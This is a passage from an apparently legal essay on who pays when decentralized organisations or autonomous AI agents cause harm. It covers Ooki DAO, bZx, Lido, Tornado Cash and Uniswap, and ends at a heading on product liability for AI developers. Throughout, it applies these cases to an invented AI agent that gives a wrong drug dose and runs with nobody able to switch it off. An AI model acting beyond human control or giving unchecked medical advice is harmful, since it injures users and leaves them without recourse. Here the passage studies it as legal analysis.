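It is also unclear whether anyone paid the penalty. DL News wrote at the time that how the CFTC would collect was "anyone's guess", and that it might try the treasury, pursue token holders as partners, or not collect at all. In its settlement order, the agency had found Bean and Kistner liable as members for debts arising from the DAO's violations. But by the CFTC's account of partnership law, it would need a separate judgment against a member before taking that member's assets.

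The protocol's users received nothing under the judgment. In 2022 the CFTC asked for restitution, which repays customers, and disgorgement, which takes away improper gains, but the final orders contained only a penalty payable to the government and a list of prohibitions. People who lost money in an earlier theft separately sued the founders and other token holders.

### How much weight the case can bear

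Ian McGinley, the CFTC's enforcement director, called the decision "precedent-setting" and a "wake-up call" for anyone hoping to avoid the law by adopting a DAO structure (CFTC, 2023). Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the cryptocurrency asset manager Grayscale, found the reasoning sound but noted that a default judgment sets only a limited precedent (Blockworks, *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*).

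Civalleri also suggested that nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO because anyone who did would have shown that they were a member, and might then have been personally liable for what it did. The judge called the absence a "strategic decision". He still had opposing arguments to consider, because four well-funded groups had contested at length whether anyone could sue a DAO, but no token holder explained to him how much control the votes really gave. The people behind an AI agent would have the same reason to stay away, and heavier liability for members would strengthen it.

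One CFTC commissioner had objected from the start. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, Mersinger (2022) agreed that bZeroX had broken the law and that conduct illegal for a company is also illegal for an association, but objected to holding Bean and Kistner liable for the DAO's violations simply because they had voted. Nothing in the Act makes members liable for an association's violations on that basis. The majority had taken the rule from three private disputes under state law, two about contracts and one about an injury from a fall.

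Mersinger imagined two token holders who are alike except that one votes once, on a proposal unrelated to trading rules. The voter becomes liable for every violation the DAO commits, and the other holder does not. A sensible holder would therefore never vote, even for a proposal to start obeying the law. Mersinger would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting, which requires knowing of the wrongdoing and intentionally helping with it.

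In its November 2022 brief, the CFTC replied that one commissioner's opinion is not the agency's position and that the lawsuit charged no individual. It said any member it later pursued could raise defences, such as having sold the tokens or voted against the unlawful conduct. It added that Ooki's members could have adopted a corporate form that limited their liability, as several states allow, but chose not to.

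This answers the complaint that members had no way to protect themselves. It helps Mersinger's voter less, because the settlement order had already treated a single vote as enough to make someone a member, and the possible defences don't help a person who cannot afford to argue them. The choice of rule hardly matters for the founders, who built the service, promoted it and announced that they were trying to escape regulation, but it matters a great deal for small investors. If a court applied an aiding-and-abetting test to the invented agent, a token buyer who knew about the dangerous dosing advice and voted to keep funding the agent could be liable, while one who had voted only on the agent's name would not be.

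### Settlements with known defendants, and a change of policy

Regulators have had an easier time when identifiable people come forward. In December 2023 BarnBridge DAO, which sold investment products built on cryptocurrency lending, settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of shares and other investments. The DAO agreed to give up nearly $1.5 million, and its two founders to pay $125,000 each. In September 2024 Mango DAO and two related organisations agreed to pay the SEC a combined total of almost $700,000 and to destroy their governance tokens. Mango's token holders had voted on the settlement beforehand. A DAO can evidently negotiate and pay when its members want to settle, but these cases are weak evidence of what happens when members prefer to stay hidden.

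American regulators have also become less inclined to bring such cases. Mersinger (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement with Uniswap Labs*, still objected that the CFTC was using enforcement where it should have written rules. Policy then moved closer to Mersinger's view. In April 2025 the US Justice Department told prosecutors to stop using criminal cases to regulate digital assets, and the CFTC's acting chair, Caroline Pham, told the agency's staff to follow the same approach. Private claimants can still cite Ooki, but they would have to pay for the search and the lawsuit themselves.

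### The judgment applied to the invented agent

If the five token buyers in the invented example have votes over the agent, the users could sue them as an association under the agent's trading name. The users could serve papers through the website and any forum the buyers use, and ask for a default judgment if nobody appears. A default would especially help the user who took the wrong dose, because the court could accept a well-drafted allegation that the service caused the injury without resolving what produced the wrong dose. That user would still have to prove the amount of the loss.

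Even with a judgment for the full $1,000,000, the users could collect only from the $80,000 wallet unless they also identified and sued the buyers individually. If a regulator also won a penalty the size of Ooki's and shared the wallet with the users in proportion to what each was owed, the users' recovery would fall from eight cents on the dollar to just under five.

Collecting the $80,000 would also require someone who can move it. The CFTC told the court that any injunction would apply to Ooki's members only to the extent they controlled the DAO. By the same reasoning, a judge might order known token buyers to vote to release an agent's funds, if their votes can do that. The order would fail if only the agent holds the key, or if the unknown person who started the agent kept a copy of it and empties the wallet first.

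The orders against web hosts may be the most useful part of the Ooki judgment for these users. Ooki's programs could stay on Ethereum without a website, whereas the agent needs a rented computer and stops if its only host switches that computer off. But a host that deletes everything could destroy the wallet's key and put the $80,000 permanently out of reach. The users would need an order requiring the host to copy and preserve the machine's data before shutting it down. The Ooki judgment required hosts to keep documents about the website, but it did not require them to hand over keys or money. It also applied only to companies providing those services in the United States.

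## The bZx and Lido cases: token holders and investors as business partners

Partnership law can give injured users someone to recover from when a service has no money, because partners are personally liable for the debts of their business. A general partnership needs no registration or written contract, so people can become partners without realising it. Two federal rulings in California let claims go ahead on the basis that holders of a DAO's governance tokens were partners in its business: the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) and Judge Vince Chhabria's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Neither judge found anyone liable, since both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

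### The test for a partnership

Under California's statute, which both judges applied, a partnership exists when at least two persons join together "to carry on as coowners a business for profit". The requirement of two persons is usually easy to meet, since companies count as persons and an investment fund can therefore be a partner. The profit requirement is also easy to meet, because the owners must have set up the business to make money but need not have received any yet.

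Most disputes are about co-ownership. Judges look above all for a right to take part in running the business, which a 1951 California decision called "virtually essential". They also consider whether the supposed partners share profits and losses, and whether they contributed money, property or work. Judges presume that someone who receives a share of the profits is a partner, but a partnership can exist without profit sharing. No partner needs complete control, and the partners can agree to let one of them manage the business.

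People become partners if they intend to run a business together, even if they don't intend to form a partnership. Two friends who buy a van together, make deliveries for paying customers and split the takings are partners even if the idea has never occurred to them. They could have avoided this by registering a company first.

Partners have joint and several liability, as members of an English association do. If one of the friends carelessly hits a cyclist during a delivery, the cyclist can recover the full loss from the other. The usual justification is that partners choose each other, share control and expect to share the profits, while the cyclist knows nothing about their arrangements. The risk that one partner has disappeared or has no money therefore falls on the other. However, a new partner is generally not liable for debts the business ran up before they joined.

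### The theft from bZx's users

*Sarcuni* involved the same trading protocol as the CFTC's case against Ooki DAO. On 5 November 2021, about ten weeks after the founders handed control to the DAO, a hacker emailed one of its developers a Word document containing malicious software. The software opened the developer's wallet, which held a key to users' funds on two of the three blockchains the protocol used. The hacker took about $55 million. The developers had already secured the funds on the third, Ethereum.

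Later that month the DAO approved a compensation plan. It offered replacements to people who had lost the DAO's own tokens, and gave other victims "debt tokens" that the DAO would gradually buy back. Nineteen victims, who had lost between $800 and $450,000 each and $1.7 million in total, sued for negligence. They claimed that full repayment under the plan would take thousands of years.

In California, negligence claims for purely financial losses usually fail unless the claimant had a "special relationship" with the defendant. Judge Larry Burns thought the claimants had plausibly alleged one. The claimants were the customers the service was meant for, and three hacks in 2020 had already taken about $9 million, so another theft was foreseeable. The protocol's creators had also allegedly told users that they never needed to worry about hackers. The defendants relied on the website's terms of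 use, but the link to those terms was in small type below at least eighteen other links, and users never had to click to accept them.

Burns then considered whether the token holders were partners. They could propose and vote on hiring, policy and spending, and could vote to distribute the treasury among themselves. The defendants replied that the votes covered only a narrow set of the protocol's settings and that nobody had agreed to bear its losses. Burns answered that partners can control only part of a business, and that an agreement to share profits normally implies an agreement to share losses. He also counted contributions of money, because people who supplied funds to the protocol's lending pool had received governance tokens in return.

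The defendants warned that unlimited liability for every token holder would be a "radical expansion" of partnership law. Burns disagreed, largely because the people behind the DAO could have registered a company with limited liability and chose not to. He cited a 1931 decision for the principle that courts should not let partners enjoy the advantages of commerce while escaping its liabilities.

On this reasoning, anyone who held even one token at the time of the theft, including a victim, could owe the entire loss. The defendants used this against the claimants, who had said that none of them held "meaningful stakes". Burns let the claim continue because the phrase could mean that the claimants held no tokens.

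Co-founder Kyle Kistner and two investors, Hashed International and AGE Crypto, stayed in the case. Both investors denied having held the tokens, but the claimants alleged that they had taken part in the DAO's decisions, which only token holders could do, and the investors had offered no evidence to the contrary. Burns dismissed the claim against the other founder, Tom Bean, because the court lacked jurisdiction over him. Bean was plausibly a partner, but jurisdiction over a partnership does not automatically extend to each partner, and his only alleged link with California was discussing the business with Kistner, who had moved there.

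Burns also dismissed the claims against two companies because the claimants had not alleged that either held tokens or shared in the DAO's management or profits. One was the founders' company, bZeroX, which had dissolved before the theft. The other was Leveragebox, which ran the trading platform when the theft happened. Dismissing the platform's operator while keeping two outside investors in the case is a strange result for a negligence claim, though Burns allowed the claimants to try again with better allegations.

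### Lido's investors

Lido DAO runs a much larger business. Ethereum relies on "validators", who deposit at least 32 ether each (worth over $99,000 in November 2024) and earn rewards for checking transactions. Lido pools smaller sums from its users, passes on 90% of the rewards to them, pays the validators 5% and keeps 5%. According to Samuels, it had more than $30 billion on deposit at one time, which would earn it about $50 million a year. Holders of its token, LDO, vote on decisions such as which validators to use.

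Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO tokens, out of a billion in existence, on a public exchange in April and May 2023. He sold them at a loss in June and sued Lido on behalf of himself and other buyers, arguing that it should have registered the tokens with the SEC. One of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus, another lived in a remote Australian territory, and the third's whereabouts were unknown. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms based in California. He conceded that the firms had not broken the securities law themselves, so his claim against them depended entirely on their being Lido's partners.

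Lido did not respond to the complaint, but some of its token holders wanted to avoid a default judgment like Ooki's. A proposal on Lido DAO's forum requested 200,000 DAI (about $200,000) for a company called Dolphin to argue for dismissal. Unchained reported that wallets belonging to a trading firm's governance team and two well-known researchers took part in the holders' vote. Dolphin then told the court that Lido was autonomous software with no operator, which anyone could copy.

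A group that votes to spend its treasury on a legal defence looks much like an organisation. Chhabria rejected Dolphin's argument on similar grounds, noting that Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had allegedly hired more than 70 employees.

The investors accepted that Lido was more than software but denied that it was a partnership. Under California's usual rules, a new partner needs the consent of all the others, and a departing partner sells their interest to the partnership, but anyone can buy or sell LDO on an exchange. Chhabria replied that partners can change these rules by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that the founders had presumably done so when they made the votes tradable.

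Lido had not yet paid profits to token holders, but Samuels alleged that it planned to. His lawyers' *Amended Complaint* (Harrow, Crooks and colleagues, 2024) quoted a member of Lido's treasury committee who compared the tokens to "equity in a startup". The member wrote that holders should definitely receive an economic reward one day, but that Lido needed to grow first.

Chhabria then considered what Samuels had alleged about each firm:

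| Investor | Tokens bought | Alleged part in running Lido | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million LDO, 10% of the supply | Guided Lido's development, contributed research and wrote code | Remained in the case |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million worth | Announced that it would take part in governance and gave an opinion on Lido's focus | Remained in the case |
| Dragonfly | $25 million worth, then more | Voted to let itself buy more tokens and said it looked forward to being more active | Remained, as "a closer call" |
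| Robot Ventures | Unknown share of a sale of 30 million LDO | None, though Lido praised its expertise and one of its founders praised Lido | Left the case |

Samuels argued that Robot Ventures must have had a similar role, since Lido had brought it in for similar reasons. Chhabria thought this might be true but found no allegation that the firm did more than buy tokens and praise the project. Samuels can ask to bring Robot Ventures back into the case if evidence shows that it took an active part.

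Dragonfly and Robot Ventures also argued that a partner must have ultimate control of the business. Chhabria held that the partners need that control only as a group, and that each needs a right to take part.

Samuels counted token holders as partners only if they had large holdings and the capacity to participate meaningfully, which excluded him. The defendants argued that he was a partner too and shared the blame, but Chhabria saw no sign that Samuels had helped to run anything. Chhabria did not yet decide who belonged to the partnership, saying that, depending on the evidence, it might range from the founders alone to everyone who held a token.

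Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish among token holders who all have a vote. He also worries that later buyers will take on the DAO's old debts. The rule protecting newcomers should prevent much of this, and Chhabria said it might reduce what some of Lido's investors owe.

Courts elsewhere might reject the partnership theory altogether. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) cites a 2017 SEC report on an early DAO with thousands of scattered, pseudonymous token traders. The SEC thought they bore "little resemblance" to genuine partners because they could hardly organise to control anything. That reasoning fits small holders like Samuels much better than a fund with a tenth of the votes.

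### Whether a forum post is enough

Miles Jennings of Andreessen Horowitz objected that, under the Lido ruling, even posting in a DAO's forum could make someone liable as a partner. His firm was a defendant and so had an interest in the point, but others also read the ruling broadly. Qureshi's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable For Lido DAO's Actions* takes it to suggest that any member who participates in governance is liable. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The "DAO Jungle" Chronicles* reads it more narrowly, saying that investors who buy tokens and actively take part "might" be liable.

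In February 2022 a token holder made a forum post of this kind on Lido's website, proposing that exchanges list LDO, and the listings that followed were central to Samuels's claim. Samuels did not sue the poster, and Chhabria did not suggest that the post had made the poster a partner. Chhabria relied on large purchases together with a role in running Lido, such as Paradigm's research and code or Dragonfly's vote. The co-ownership element would also be hard to prove against someone who posts but owns no tokens.

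Jennings has a better point about his own firm. Chhabria relied on Andreessen Horowitz's announcement that it would participate, one opinion it gave about governance, and its purchase of $70 million worth of tokens. The announcement and the opinion are little more than forum posts, so his conclusion rested largely on the size of the purchase. A holder of 132 tokens could write the same words without any real influence over the DAO.

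Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* adds that Chhabria described the investors as having taken an active role "or intended to do so". A defendant cannot disprove an alleged intention on a motion to dismiss, and many defendants settle a class action once that motion fails because producing the evidence is expensive. An investor can therefore lose a lot of money even if a trial would have cleared it.

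Jennings's warning fits *Sarcuni* more closely, since under Burns's reasoning even a silent token holder would be a partner. Neither judge's view binds other courts, and no appeals court seems to have chosen between them.

Neither case appears to have reached a reported judgment or settlement. Chhabria allowed Samuels to begin collecting evidence from the defendants immediately. The latest entry in Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* is from January 2025, when the law firm Susman Godfrey asked to help lead the lawsuit. Law360's *Sarcuni et al v. bZx DAO et al* lists nothing after July 2022, but it also omits Burns's 2023 ruling, so the lack of later entries is only weak evidence that nothing happened. In *Houghton v. Leshner*, a similar case about Compound DAO, the parties were still arguing in December 2024 over whether the claimants could represent a wider class of buyers, according to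 the docket on PacerMonitor.

### The partnership test applied to the invented agent

The agent that sells travel bookings and health advice is a for-profit business. If its five token buyers can vote on its spending and instructions, a court in California could find that they own the business together. Any one of them could then owe the whole $920,000 that the wallet cannot cover.

The users would not have to find all five. Chhabria held that a claimant need not name every partner, and claimants can sue a partnership and its partners in the same case. The users could sue just one buyer whose wallet leads to a real name, even if the person who started the agent never came forward. That buyer could claim shares from the other four, and if all five could pay equally, each would lose $184,000. If the other four had vanished or had no money, the identified buyer would bear the entire amount.

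Someone who invested $8,000 may not be able to pay $920,000. Partnership liability is most useful to claimants when a partner is rich, which helps explain why Samuels sued investment funds. A buyer in another country might also escape a California court's jurisdiction, as Bean did, even if the agent had served many Californians.

A buyer's liability also depends on when they joined. Suppose one buyer sold their tokens to a newcomer after the travellers lost their bookings but before the agent gave the wrong advice about the dose. The newcomer would probably owe the travellers nothing, but could be liable for the full $368,000 still owed to the injured user after that user received a proportionate share of the wallet.

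The users would still need a valid claim against the business. The travellers could sue for breach of contract, which avoids the rule against negligence claims for purely financial losses. That rule would not apply to the injured user, who suffered physical harm, but this user would need to show that somebody in the partnership was careless. Letting the agent advise on doses without any checks might count as carelessness.

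If the buyers paid $8,000 for a token with no vote and did nothing else, they are probably not partners. Their position would be close to that of Robot Ventures, but the claimants' case against them would be weaker because LDO carried votes. A regular share of the profits would increase the buyers' risk by raising the presumption of partnership, though they could point out that they had no say in the business.

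It is less clear whether buyers who have votes but never use them are partners. Under *Sarcuni* they probably would be. Under Samuels's theory a court would consider their capacity to participate. Five equal holders would each have a fifth of the votes, twice Paradigm's share of Lido, so they would not be minor participants even if they had invested little. But Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because Samuels had not alleged that it participated or planned to, so buyers who never vote would have a reasonable defence.

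### Less liability as the agent takes over

An investor who wanted to avoid being treated as a partner under the Lido case would buy tokens, never vote and say nothing in public about helping. That investor would also be less likely to notice dangerous advice or press for a fix. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger made a similar complaint about penalising voters in the Ooki case. The problem is worse with AI agents, because the software can take over the decisions that would have made its funders partners.

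Suppose the five buyers vote on everything important, including the prices, the suppliers and whether the agent may give medical advice. They look very much like partners. A year later they vote only on an annual budget and let the agent decide the rest. Burns thought limited powers were enough, so they might still be partners. In the third year they give up the budget vote, and the agent sends them a monthly payment without consulting them. Their share of the profits still suggests a partnership, but they no longer have the right to manage, which judges consider virtually essential.

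The agent has no legal personality, so it cannot take their place as a partner. If the person who started it has also given up control, there may be no two people left who carry on the business together. Dolphin's argument failed for Lido because people voted and worked there. In that case it would be much closer to the truth, because an agent can have a large treasury without any employees or voters.

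A court might resist this outcome by treating the decision to hand everything to the agent as a business decision by the partners, and holding them liable for the debts that followed for as long as they stayed in the business. Burns's dislike of arrangements that keep the profits and shed the liabilities supports this approach. But the argument is hard to apply to someone who buys a token after the handover and never had any control to give away. Making that buyer pay would probably require a new statutory duty on funders.

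If the buyers keep the power to switch the agent off, a claimant can argue under the present test that they still have a right to take part in running the business, even if they have never used it. Giving up that power gives them a better defence, but it may also be the most dangerous course for users, because nobody can then stop the agent when it starts giving out wrong doses.

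## Tornado Cash and Uniswap: code that nobody owns and authors who were not held liable for its misuse

Judges let claims against bZx's and Lido's token holders go ahead largely because the holders could vote on how the business ran. Some developers have given up that kind of control by making their programs impossible for anyone to change. In three American cases about such programs, the government or people who had lost money tried to act against the code or its authors. They mostly failed, but in August 2025 a jury convicted one author, Roman Storm, of a crime.

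### Why the sanctions on Tornado Cash failed

Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that hides the otherwise public trail of cryptocurrency payments. A user sends, say, 100 ether to a pool that accepts only deposits of that size, and the user receives a secret key. Anyone with the key can later withdraw 100 ether to a new wallet. If five people have made deposits, an observer can't easily tell whose money is being withdrawn, and with a thousand depositors it is much harder. One user donated to Ukraine this way to avoid the attention of Russian hackers, and North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money.

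The pools are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run set steps when someone sends them a transaction. A developer can make a smart contract "immutable", which means that nobody can change or remove it and the developer cannot reverse that choice. Tornado Cash's developers put their programs on Ethereum in 2019 and could at first update the pools. In 2020 they gave up this power in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, which left at least 20 contracts immutable. They then created a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose token holders could vote on new projects and optional features but could not change the pools.

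In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use the pools. Six users sued. The sanctions statute lets the President block "any property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and a district judge accepted that the pools were property. An appeals court reversed that decision in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody had been able to keep anyone out of the pools since the ceremony. Even under the sanctions, the pools kept running and the North Koreans could still collect their money.

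The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which list contracts and services as kinds of property. The district judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, whose owner makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine's owner can restock, move or unplug it, while nobody could shut down the pools. A contract needs two parties, and a person who uses a pool deals only with software. He didn't think the pools were services either, because a service involves human effort. He called them tools that start working only when a user makes a deposit or enters a key.

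The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools. Some users paid an intermediary called a relayer to cover the blockchain's transaction fee, which made a withdrawal harder to trace. Part of the relayer's payment could go to token holders. Willett found that this money passed through a separate contract that people could still change, and that the pools themselves earned nothing for their creators.

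The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025. The Fifth Circuit's ruling offers narrow protection, because it interprets a single statute from 1977 and leaves open whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that the government can sanction. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, and that the court's reasoning would not seem to cover them. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that requires a DAO's smart contracts to be amendable. A DAO that complies may bring its programs back within the reach of sanctions.

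### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Federal prosecutors in New York had charged Storm and another founder, Roman Semenov, in August 2023, while the sanctions were still in force. Storm faced separate charges of conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and to break sanctions. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the indictment alleged that the founders knew criminals were using the platform and failed to put controls in place. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) treats the important question as whether developers can be criminally liable for what other people do with their software.

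The two sides disagreed about whether a business must control the assets it moves to count as a money transmitter. The Blockchain Association (2024), an industry group, argued in a brief that it must, and that nobody at Tornado Cash could take a user's ether out of a pool. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected this reading of the statute before the trial and let the charge stand.

The defendant's knowledge became more important after May 2025, when prosecutors dropped the allegation that Tornado Cash should have registered with the Treasury. Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* connects this step with a change of policy at the Justice Department. The remaining money-transmitting charge concerned a business that moves funds the defendant knows to be criminal. A bank clerk who processes a thief's transfer might commit this crime, but only if the clerk knows where the money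 came from.

On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge and could not agree on the other two. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, put the criminal proceeds at more than $1 billion. Jurors had only to tick "guilty" or "not guilty" for each charge on the verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), so the form doesn't show which of Storm's acts persuaded them or how much control they thought he had.

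The law firm Cravath notes that the indictment placed this conspiracy between March and August 2022, about two years after the pools became immutable. Storm could not have changed the pools by then, so the case against him probably depended on the business around them, such as the website and the register of relayers, which people could still alter.

Even that may not be enough to sustain the conviction. DL News reported that at an April 2026 hearing on Storm's request for an acquittal, Failla repeatedly asked whether keeping Tornado Cash running or releasing software updates was criminal in itself, but told the lawyers not to read too much into her questions. By late August she had not ruled on the request, and she moved the retrial on the two undecided charges to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The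 DeFi Education Fund, which supports Storm, says the existing conviction carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

### Uniswap's users and the scam tokens

Failla was also the judge in the main civil case about authors' liability, *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc*. The claimants had bought fraudulent tokens from anonymous issuers through Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange made of smart contracts. Failla (2023) wrote that they had "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant". They sued Uniswap Labs, the company that developed the exchange, along with its chief executive Hayden Adams, a related foundation and three investment firms. Two of the firms, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, were later defendants in the Lido case.

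People on Uniswap trade with a pool of two tokens rather than with each other. The program sets the price by the rule

$$x \times y = k$$

where x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool, and k stays the same during a trade. Suppose an issuer invents a token and opens a pool with 10 ether and a million of the new tokens, so that k is 10 million. A buyer pays in 10 ether. The pool now holds 20 ether, so it can keep only 500,000 tokens, and the buyer receives the other 500,000 (ignoring fees). The token's price in the pool has risen fourfold, from 0.00001 to 0.00004 ether, which may attract more buyers. In a "rug pull", the issuer then withdraws everything in the pool. The issuer leaves with 20 ether after putting in 10, and the buyer has half a million tokens that nobody wants.

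The buyers argued that Labs had sold them unregistered securities, and that they could cancel their trades under a federal law that voids contracts that break its rules. Failla dismissed both claims in August 2023. The programs Labs helped write were the same for every pool and could handle lawful trades, such as ether for a form of bitcoin. The fraud came from what the issuers did with their own tokens. She wrote that it "defies logic" to hold someone who drafts such code liable under this law for a stranger's misuse of it.

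The buyers compared Labs to a company that makes self-driving cars with a dangerous flaw. Failla thought their suit was more like suing the payment app Venmo because somebody had used it to pay for drugs. She also saw merit in the defendants' comparison to a customer who uses a self-driving car to rob a bank. In both the Venmo and bank robbery examples, another human causes the harm.

In February 2025 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, agreed. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025), it likened the claim to holding the New York Stock Exchange liable for a fraudulent share sale. The judges did not decide whether the investors controlled Uniswap, because the buyers had not shown that anyone the investors might have controlled broke the law. Their order, which sets no precedent, sent the state-law claims back to Failla, who had wrongly declined to hear them.

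The buyers now alleged that Labs and Adams had aided the issuers' fraud and profited from it. Failla dismissed the case for good on 2 March 2026. According to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators*, the aiding claim required actual knowledge of the fraud and substantial assistance with it. The buyers pointed to general warnings on social media and a report about scams on the exchange, but neither mentioned the tokens they had bought. Failla added that "merely creating an environment where fraud could exist" does not amount to helping with it. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) traces this reasoning to *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court held that a terrorist group's use of social media did not by itself make the social media companies liable for a terrorist attack.

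The claim about profits failed because the buyers had not alleged that Labs collected any fees during the period in question. Traders paid a 0.3% fee on each trade, which went to the people who supplied the pool. The code included a switch that could divert a sixth of this fee to the protocol, but as of the 2023 ruling nobody had turned it on.

Labs controlled its own website and had removed some tokens from it, although people could still trade them by other routes. If a victim had warned Labs about a particular token and Labs had kept listing it, the buyers would have had a much stronger argument that Labs knew about the fraud. They would still have needed to show that the listing substantially helped the fraud.

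### An agent compared with a fixed program

An AI agent on a rented computer is much more like the vending machine than like Tornado Cash's pools. Its hosts can switch off the computers it runs on, and anyone with access to those computers can rewrite its instructions. A person can also own the money in its wallet, even if nobody knows who does, so *Van Loon* is a poor reason for a court to refuse to seize it.

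One part of the opinion could hurt an agent's customers. Willett reasoned that if Tornado Cash's developers had ever made users an offer, they withdrew it when they made the pools immutable. The person who launched a travel agent of this kind might argue that giving up control ended all contracts with customers. A court that could attribute the agent's contracts to the launcher would probably resist that argument, at least for customers who had already paid.

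An agent fits the idea of a tool that waits for a user less well than a pool does. A pool does nothing until somebody makes a deposit, and then does exactly what its code prescribes. An agent can look for customers, decide what to offer them and answer a medical question that its author never considered. The author can truthfully say that they did not choose the answer, but an injured user can reply that releasing software whose actions nobody can list in advance calls for more care.

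*Risley* is also easier to distinguish than its strong language suggests. The buyers lost money because human issuers cheated them, whereas nobody told the agent in the invented example to recommend the wrong dose. The buyers' comparison to a self-driving car with a dangerous flaw fits the dosing example rather well, while the comparison with Venmo does not. Failla rejected the car comparison partly because misconduct by token issuers is not like a manufacturing defect, so the ruling leaves room for a claim that an agent is a defective product. If the person who launched the agent had told it to take payments and never book the trips, the case would look like *Risley*, because a human would have used general-purpose software to commit fraud.

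The requirement of actual knowledge matters less for an injured user than it did for the token buyers, because the user can claim negligence, which requires showing only that a careful author would have foreseen the danger. The user would do better with that claim than with one for aiding a fraud. A person can aid a fraud only if someone else commits one, and the agent legally cannot, so the user would have to prove what the unknown launcher intended. None of these three cases decided a negligence claim.

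### The author of the invented agent's software

Suppose that one person wrote the open-source software in the invented example, published it for free and had nothing more to do with it. This author has no access to the rented machine and has never heard of the agent. The 300 travellers have no contract with the author, and an aiding claim would almost certainly fail under the reasoning in *Risley*, because the software can also run an honest business.

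The user who took the wrong dose has a somewhat better claim because the loss comes from a physical injury. The author might owe the $368,000 that the wallet would not cover. California's AB 316 would stop the author from blaming the agent's autonomy. But the author could still argue that the model or the launcher's instructions caused the wrong dose, and that someone who gives away general-purpose code owes no duty of care to strangers.

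A fee would change the author's position only slightly. If the software automatically sent its author 1% of customers' payments, the author would have received $6,000 from the travellers' $600,000. A successful claim for unjust enrichment, which makes a defendant give up a gain, would return $20 to each traveller. The fee might be more useful as evidence that the author was running a business rather than just publishing code.

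Control and knowledge together would make a much larger difference. Suppose the author can send automatic updates to every running copy, and a customer reports that the agent is recommending a dangerous dose. The author reads the report but does nothing, and a week later another user follows the advice. The author knew about the specific danger and could have prevented the injury, which neither the claimants in *Risley* nor the Treasury in *Van Loon* could show. A court might still hesitate to impose liability for a mere failure to act, but that objection is weaker when the author maintains the running copies.

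A company that publishes agent software and rents out the servers, as Conway Research does with Automaton, has even more control because it can turn off the machine. It also takes money from the agent and has an address for complaints. Such a company could not rely on *Risley* with much confidence once it had received a specific warning.

An author could try to avoid these risks by removing the update channel, as Tornado Cash's developers did with their pools. That would help someone who then stopped working on the software. Storm's conviction, if it stands, suggests that removing the channel would not protect an author who kept running a business around the software while knowing what it was doing.

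## American claims against AI developers: Garcia v. Character Technologies and California v. OpenAI

The company that trained the model behind an untraceable agent may be the only business involved that is publicly known and can pay a large judgment. An injured user has no contract with that company, so the natural claim is product liability, which lets people sue a manufacturer they have never dealt with. American judges have only begun to decide whether product liability covers AI.

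### How American product liability works

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law made by judges. In 1963 the California Supreme Court let a man injured by a power tool recover damages from its maker without proving that the maker had been careless. Most states adopted a similar rule, under which a business that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the physical harm the defect causes. The injured person can also claim negligence if the evidence supports it.

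The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used similarly. Services don't count, and courts have usually excluded ideas and information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, eaten what they picked and needed liver transplants. The court treated the book's advice as ideas, unlike aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It added that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

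The claimant must also show a defect. A cracked bottle in a sound batch has a manufacturing defect because it departs from the maker's design, and a corrupted copy of an AI model might have one too. A design defect affects every unit, such as a car fuel tank placed where a minor collision will rupture it. A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning or instructions that would have made it reasonably safe.

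Judges use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is hard to apply to medical advice from an AI agent because people's expectations vary so much. Under the second, judges compare the product's risks with the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. Suppose an agent could check each dose against a medical database for two cents, and the check would prevent one $400,000 injury in every 100,000 answers. The expected saving is $4 per answer, so a developer would struggle to justify leaving the check out. California lets claimants use either test. Under the second, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

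### Garcia v. Character Technologies

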